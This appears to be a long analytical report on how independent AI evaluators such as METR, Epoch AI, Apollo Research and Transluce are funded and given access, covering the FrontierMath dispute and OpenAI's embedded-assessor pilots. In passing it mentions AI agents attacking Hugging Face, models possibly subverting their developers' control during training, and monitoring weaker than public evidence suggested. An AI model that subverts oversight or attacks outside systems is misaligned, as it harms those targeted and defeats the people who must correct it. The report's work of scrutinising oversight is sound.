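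The new rule could be expensive. Under the old limit, company employees could have supplied up to about $35 million of the $71 million.

The phrase "at the direction of" covers an employee who asks a charitable fund to send money to METR. It does not obviously cover a former employee who still owns shares, or a pooled fund that takes employees' money and chooses the recipients itself. It also does not cover investors in AI companies, such as Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake in an AI company would rule out some of the field's most established donors.

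Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, describes another possible funding link between METR and Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. The grant would be about 14% of the $71 million if it is part of that total. Coefficient's indirect support deserves a mention in any account of METR's funding, but its link to Anthropic is thin. The link runs from donors who invested in Anthropic to Coefficient, then to RAND, then to METR, and Anthropic has no evident say at any step.

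### Free tokens, shared offices and friends

AI companies still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", the units of text that companies charge for when customers use their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are effectively income. This is partly right, because free tokens spare METR a real expense. But METR now has enough money to buy a good deal of access to public models if a company cut off its supply. The access that companies give it to unreleased models and internal records would be harder to replace, because METR cannot buy it.

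METR also hires from the same small pool of people as the AI companies. It says its work requires researchers who might otherwise join an AI company, and it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Barnes and the economist Tom Cunningham both previously worked at OpenAI. Hiring such people gives METR the knowledge it needs to judge the companies' arguments, but it also creates conflicts of interest involving former colleagues and possible future employers.

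METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules that bind accountants, and proposes that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This seems sensible, because an outside review would cost little relative to METR's budget and would produce a published finding to replace arguments about who knows whom.

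METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Suppose a METR researcher shares a flat with an Anthropic engineer, and METR needs someone to test monitoring software that the engineer's team built. The researcher owns no Anthropic shares, and the two never discuss work. A reasonable outsider could still think she would hesitate to embarrass her flatmate, so she has a conflict of interest even if her judgement is sound. The obvious remedy is for her to recuse herself, but if she is the only person at METR who understands this kind of software, METR might keep her on the job, add a second reviewer and disclose that the two live together. Gyges says METR tells the press it has about 35 people, and an organisation of that size could easily face this choice.

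Confidentiality makes such ties harder for outsiders to check. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to "internally siloed", which apply to company relationships and funding as well as to model access. Companies would probably not share unreleased models without such rules, and a serious leak could end their cooperation, as could a harsh review. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

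### Why METR said its first pilots were not audits

METR's early work shows how little an evaluator can say when a company sets all the terms. Then called ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people began to describe it as an auditor. In a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

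One reason was that METR had done the work under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had also made no formal promise to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. If METR had found a serious danger and a company had ignored the warning, the public might never have heard about either. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation would need. It said in the same statement that becoming a third-party evaluator would depend partly on companies being keen to work with it and giving it the necessary access.

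METR took no payment for these pilots, but its freedom to publish still depended on the contract.

The terms had improved by 2026. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions, except those noted in the text. Readers of the early pilots could not learn even this much about the missing evidence.

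### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews parts of them. In May 2026 METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. Each has an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how the criticism changed during the exchange with the company (METR, 2026).

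A second review followed on 20 October. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

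Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, after the company commented, and kept all their conclusions. The review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. METR also accepted that the current risk was low, which counts against the worry that its donors, some of whom fear an AI catastrophe, push it to exaggerate the danger.

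The unused veto is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may have been willing to publish any criticism or only this one. The public would not learn of a review that a company blocked unless the evaluator had the right to mention it, so the published reviews cannot show what would happen if METR dealt with a less tolerant company or made a more damaging finding. The October review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and its three authors did not have the much deeper access that Anthropic was about to give METR.

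### More access, and more to redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic could still require redactions, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

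METR used that right three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

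On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The finding is awkward for Anthropic, which uses such thresholds to manage risk, and it was made public even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

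In October METR saw relatively little and published its review without redactions, while in November it saw far more but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company speeds up its research. Still, the more METR sees, the more its readers have to take on trust, so its donors, friendships and hiring matter more.

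### How much the refusal of money is worth

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can tell METR to leave. METR's 35 or so employees would also have to monitor a company with thousands.

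METR's work has value, even though the comparison with banks claims too much and six people cannot follow everything that happens inside Anthropic. A METR researcher found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and METR has repeatedly said publicly that the company's arguments did not fully support its conclusions. Scrutiny like this can make it harder for a company to overstate its case, even when the evaluator has no power to punish it.

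Refusing company money reduces, but does not remove, the pressure on METR to soften a draft. If a company responded to a damaging review by ending all cooperation, an evaluator that earned 60% of its income from that company would lose most of its revenue and perhaps half its staff. METR would lose its next assessment with that company, but it could still pay its staff and study public models.

By taking no money from AI companies, METR has removed one of their two main sources of influence over an evaluator. The other is access, which METR still needs from the companies, as a paid evaluator does. Funding and access are partly connected, though, because METR's progress report to its supporters stresses its "unprecedented access" to models and information. If several companies shut METR out, donors might eventually decide that their money could do more elsewhere.

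Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator is useful here. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely passes the financial part of this test, apart from the tokens. It does less well on the operational part, since the embedded team works with Anthropic's equipment, in Anthropic's space, for as long as Anthropic allows. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR cannot repeat a test on an internal model after the company withdraws permission. (Hugging Face has an interest in the question, as it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.)

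Voluntary access also affects which companies are scrutinised. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests that concern only Anthropic, three that concern only OpenAI, including a study of monitoring inside OpenAI, and none devoted to Google or Meta. The most open companies therefore receive the most published criticism, which gives a company that wants to avoid embarrassment a reason to stay closed.

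Other evaluators doubt that refusing payment is the right model for the whole field. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in older and larger industries. METR can manage without company fees because it is well known and has many donors. A new evaluator without that reputation or donor base might have to charge companies or close.

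METR's funding rules do not reduce its dependence on AI companies for access, but legal requirements could. Once Illinois begins requiring annual audits of large developers in 2028, a developer may be able to refuse a particular auditor, but not every auditor. Such a law would still need to specify what auditors may publish, because most of METR's best evidence remained secret even when it had deep access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

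## Epoch AI and the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data and forecasts about AI, such as how fast the largest data centres are growing and how well new models do on hard tests. Unlike METR, which refuses company money, Epoch does paid work for AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch to build a mathematics test under a contract that let OpenAI decide when Epoch could reveal OpenAI's role. OpenAI allowed this only when it was about to use the test to promote a new model.

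### What FrontierMath is

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to score and compare AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, so software can grade the answer.

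Epoch keeps nearly all the problems unpublished, because a model trained on a problem and its answer could repeat the answer without solving the problem. The original set had 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned.

### From the commission to the apology

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and chose OpenAI, which commissioned the 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Neither side has published the price. Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, and one outsider used its job advertisements to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million.

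Epoch launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company as the funder but had not yet received it, so the paper describing the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch posted a new version of the paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The new version did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

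The dispute became public in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The contractor wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. The contractor believed most people took this to mean that only Epoch would run the test.

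Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have "made transparency with our contributors a non-negotiable part" of the deal. One mathematician wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that they had guessed from the start that OpenAI was the sponsor. They had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and were glad to have stayed.

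### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models whenever it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test theirs.

Besiroglu at first said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funding source. This only partly excused not telling the mathematicians. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the agreement did not stop it from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company.

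OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. The contract protected OpenAI's property and its control over publicity, but protecting the test depended on trusting OpenAI to keep its word. Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, since outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

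Epoch's account of what it had held back also changed. Besiroglu referred to a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing this set. Epoch later clarified that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this a sham because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. Romer is right that withholding solutions does not stop deliberate cheating, though it does prevent the answers from entering training data by accident.

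Epoch held back more of Tier 4. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* to show OpenAI's access to the unpublished problems before Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026.

| Problem set | OpenAI has question and solution | OpenAI has question only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

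Romer's objection does not apply to the 20 problems in the last column.

### Secrecy, access and the score

Critics tended to treat their complaints about secrecy, access to the test, and the score as one scandal, but the evidence for each complaint is very different.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's involvement was initially secret. Early versions of the paper did not mention the company, and Epoch has admitted that it should have told its contributors more. The secrecy was a fault regardless of o3's score, because some mathematicians would not have wanted to help an AI company improve its models, and others might have charged OpenAI more than they would charge a charity.

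OpenAI's access to the problems is also undisputed, but how much it helped OpenAI is unknown. Training on the answers is the crudest way to exploit a test, but a developer that can run the benchmark at will can also test dozens of experimental models on it and keep whichever changes raise the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* adds that the worked solutions could help a company check software that grades a model's reasoning step by step. A verbal promise not to train on the data would not clearly rule out either use.

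There is no public evidence that OpenAI did these things. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese was not a neutral witness, but the timing gives the denial some support. One commenter thought that work on the problems had begun only around September 2024, which left little time before o3 appeared in December. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own similar test without much delay.

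The complaint about the score is the weakest of the three. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3. Marcus seemed vindicated in April 2025, when Epoch published its own test of the version of o3 that OpenAI had released. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated, and *Nobody’s Perfect* gives Epoch's figure as 10%. A reader of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* complained of a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%.

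These gaps have fairly ordinary explanations. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let it use much more computing power on each problem. OpenAI may also have given the model better tools, and it tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI's headline figure was therefore a poor guide to what its customers would get, but the gap is not evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. OpenAI had most of the solutions, so if the released model had memorised them, it should have done well in Epoch's test too. This does not rule out memorisation in the December version of o3, which Epoch never tested.

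Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did so within three months and published a score less than half of OpenAI's, although OpenAI could still see all the questions.

A more direct test for an unfair advantage is to compare a model's results on problems that OpenAI could see with its results on those it could not. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were among the 20 that Epoch had held back (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro were 25% and 55%.

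On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. This is the pattern one would expect from leaked answers, but Epoch AI reports that neither this difference nor the model's difference on Tier 4 was statistically significant.

These comparisons are reassuring but not conclusive. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier than the rest, which could hide an advantage on the others. Scores for Anthropic's and Google's models on both groups would help, because those companies had seen neither. If their models also did much better on the held-back problems, the gap would be due to difficulty rather than anything OpenAI did.

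Errors in the benchmark have mattered more than anything critics have shown about OpenAI's access. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every model's score rose, though the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). Those scores are far above the 25% that caused the dispute, and OpenAI's ownership of the benchmark has not kept its models in the lead.

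Some mathematicians and programmers thought the reaction was excessive. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), which records discussions among users of the proof-checking software, Jason Rute agreed that Epoch had made a "huge mistake" but thought people were being "way too hard" on it. He noted that many earlier benchmarks were public, so any company could have trained on them. This does not excuse the secrecy. It is a fair reply to the complaint about access, except that FrontierMath was open to only one company.

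### How Epoch takes company money now

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The benchmark's main pages now say that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch often gives the exact numbers when it reports a new OpenAI score.

Epoch has also changed who owns its tests. In July 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have not been able to answer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers. OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. The solutions cannot leak because they do not exist yet, but the worry that a buyer could use the test to develop models remains, because buyers can check as many attempts as they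 like. However, OpenAI's rivals can now buy the same access.

Another benchmark removes even that advantage. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems in September, and Epoch published the problems and the code for running the test. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within the standard budget. Epoch then used far more computing power and raised the total to five, but it kept the official score at 3% and reported the extra attempts separately. In December 2024, by contrast, the public had seen only OpenAI's best figure for o3.

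Companies also pay Epoch to test particular models. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It reported a score of 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems. Google DeepMind commissioned a test of a mathematics system in 2026. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. The system solved 23 of 48 problems.

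Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and with governments, investment firms and METR. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it can publish the work and will have full editorial independence. It presents these as considerations rather than fixed conditions, and it makes exceptions to publication for some sensitive government work. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors do not subsidise companies.

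Most of Epoch's income comes from donors, chiefly Coefficient Giving, which has given about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects to need more money if AI does well. These shares are part of a diversified portfolio, but they still give Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures.

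A rule like METR's would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, because Epoch would have had no company sponsor to hide and no company would have had a claim to the problems. The rule might also have delayed the benchmark or made it smaller. Still, if the outside estimate of the benchmark's cost is roughly right, a philanthropist could have paid for it. Coefficient's general grant to Epoch in April 2024 was $4.1 million, at least twice that estimate.

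The xAI contract suggests that the main problem in 2024 was OpenAI's ownership of the test and its veto over disclosure, rather than the payment. An evaluator can refuse those terms and still accept the fee. Epoch also depends less than METR on companies' cooperation, since it can score most models once they are on sale.

Disclosure does not remove the temptation to please a repeat customer, and OpenAI has signed two more contracts with Epoch in 2026. One was for an audit of FrontierMath's data, so OpenAI seems to have helped pay to correct the test as well as to create it. Epoch does not publish the value of its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much income it would lose if OpenAI stopped being a client. It may also leave contracts worth less than $30,000 out of its disclosures.

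## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the evaluators' own standard of independence

Unlike Epoch AI, an evaluator that wants to know how a company trains its models, or uses them before release, has to work inside that company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements to let four outside organisations work this way. A group of evaluators had already published the conditions they wanted for such work, along with a standard for their own independence. OpenAI met some of the conditions, and the evaluators' standard also has gaps.

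### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, these evaluators would check that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

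The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents had made the case for such access more urgent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught that problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying model behaviour, as on the model itself.

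On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, set out five conditions for this work in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The heads of several groups that might win the work also signed, among them Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. Their groups could benefit from some of the conditions, such as secure funding for embedded evaluators. But the conditions also bar evaluators from other significant business with the companies they assess.

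OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported each argument and whether staff had kept to its conditions. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the option to request redactions.

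### The four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that tests models and builds tools for overseeing them. Goodfire is an investor-backed company whose software analyses what happens inside a model. The table combines information from OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

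| Assessor | Length and staff | Subject of the assessment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Not stated by OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Not stated by OpenAI | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | Not stated by OpenAI |
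| METR | Not stated by OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | None, under METR's general policy |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The blanks in the payment column matter because OpenAI pays some evaluators. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. If it made the same offer in 2026, Apollo and Goodfire may be earning fees, which readers of their reports would want to know.

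Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. There is nothing wrong with a company hiring experts to improve its training, but work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers gives the public little help in judging OpenAI's claims. Counting Goodfire among four "independent assessors" therefore makes the programme sound larger than it is.

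### OpenAI's rules compared with the evaluators' conditions

The table sets the letter's conditions beside the rules that OpenAI published with the pilots.

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's published rule |
|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on findings, and full editorial control | Assessors publish independently. Rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods are still in preparation |
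| Different viewpoints: several expert organisations covering a range of risks, free to say where their conclusions differ | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards at first, with other safety questions to follow |
| Transparency: public methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and time-limited redactions to protect critical interests only | Public reports, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. A board committee receives unredacted reports and can speak to assessors in private |
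| Protection from retaliation: safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | None stated |
| Access: the same as senior employees have for comparable risk assessments, with candid one-to-one talks with staff | Access agreed project by project. Staff authorised by OpenAI may talk off the record |

OpenAI has moved furthest on publication. In 2025 it reviewed and approved assessors' publications in advance, and sample clauses from its contracts made even the agreement's terms confidential (OpenAI). Apollo and Transluce can now describe their terms openly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The history of unpublished drug trials suggests that these rights are valuable.

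The Transluce agreement also contains a serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the models on sale but miss it in the internal one. The public report could discuss only the models on sale, so a reader might conclude that the tests work. Transluce may say that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and the board committee will receive the full findings. But the restriction still keeps from the public the kind of evidence that made embedding worthwhile, because Apollo's main argument was that dangers can arise long before release.

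OpenAI's employees talk to assessors off the record, so assessors can use what they hear but cannot publish it or attribute it to anyone. These rules are less restrictive than they first appear, because an assessor who wants to publish a fact can ask OpenAI for an attested statement, which confirms, corrects or clarifies it in the company's name. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could look for proof in the records it can see, or ask OpenAI to attest to the fact. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal. The procedure protects employees who speak frankly, and a series of refusals would embarrass the company, but OpenAI still helps decide which facts the public can read.

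Disagreements go first to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and executives, who have a fixed period to settle them. Any that remain go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI calls this committee independent, and the assessors' right to speak to it privately satisfies one of the letter's demands. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano founded the research centre where METR began, so he has a tie to the other side of any dispute with METR. Because the committee is drawn from this board, it is not an outside arbitrator, though it can correct OpenAI's managers.

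The programme has already begun without rules on conflicts of interest, which is a weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that personal relationships and financial interests matter, and says it is working out with the assessors when to request recusal. It also has some control over who assesses it, because it must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic, so it would help if assessors reported how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

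OpenAI's stated reason for cooling-off periods is to protect competitive information. METR also has staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI would not want someone to go straight from assessing one company to assessing the other with fresh knowledge of both. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for job moves. A rule that only protects secrets could stop a METR employee from assessing two rivals in the same month but still let that employee take a job at OpenAI the day after assessing its safeguards.

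### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics said within days that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wanted interviews with employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

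Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must include OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with concerns could reasonably decide not to raise them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The spokesperson also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

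Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but it does not answer the complaint, because Altman promised access like an employee's and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The claim that there were no standards is also not quite right, since the AI Evaluator Forum had published a definition of the right level of access two months earlier. OpenAI could have argued that the definition was unworkable. It has a good case for moving slowly at first, because an outsider with a senior researcher's access could leak material worth billions of dollars or lose it to hackers. But this risk does not explain why OpenAI's announcement tied the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and, as Mowshowitz noticed, left out Altman's broader pledge.

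By December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the complaint is consistent with Apollo's published plan, which covers four questions across training, testing and internal use. Access to one part of one model's training would not be enough to answer all four.

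In September Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations might not "amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over companies' decisions, but Apollo went ahead anyway. An evaluator that accepts poor terms and publicises them gives outsiders more information than one that stays away, but it also lets the company say that independent experts are working inside it. Whether Apollo made the right choice will depend on how bluntly its two planned reports describe the questions it could not answer.

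### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes how companies should treat evaluators. The Forum also published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR applied AEF-1 to its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce applied it to a study of how models respond to people with mental health problems. Transluce will use it again to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

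AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its rules in order to criticise them. Three requirements deal with the evaluator's own independence:

- Requirement 2.2 is that the "system provider", meaning the company whose AI is under test, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's subsidiary would fail.
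- Requirement 2.3 is that the evaluator has published a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations and follows it.
- Requirement 2.4 is that the evaluator clearly disclosed the potential conflicts relevant to this particular evaluation. The checklist breaks this down into questions. For example, evaluators must report any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in them, and say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

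Only one of these three requirements, 2.2, prohibits a relationship outright. The other two require the evaluator to have a policy and to tell readers about its ties, but leave it to decide who should step aside. If a developer supplied 20% of an evaluator's income but had no say in how the evaluator was run, the evaluator could probably meet requirement 2.2. It would then have to disclose the money and follow its own policy. The protection AEF-1 gives therefore depends heavily on that policy.

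### Transluce's policy as a worked example

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows requirement 2.3 and is unusually specific about its finances. In 2025 Transluce received 6% of its revenue from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees, all as donations with no conditions attached. It received nothing from AI companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation. It may do so in future if both it and the developer disclose the payment.

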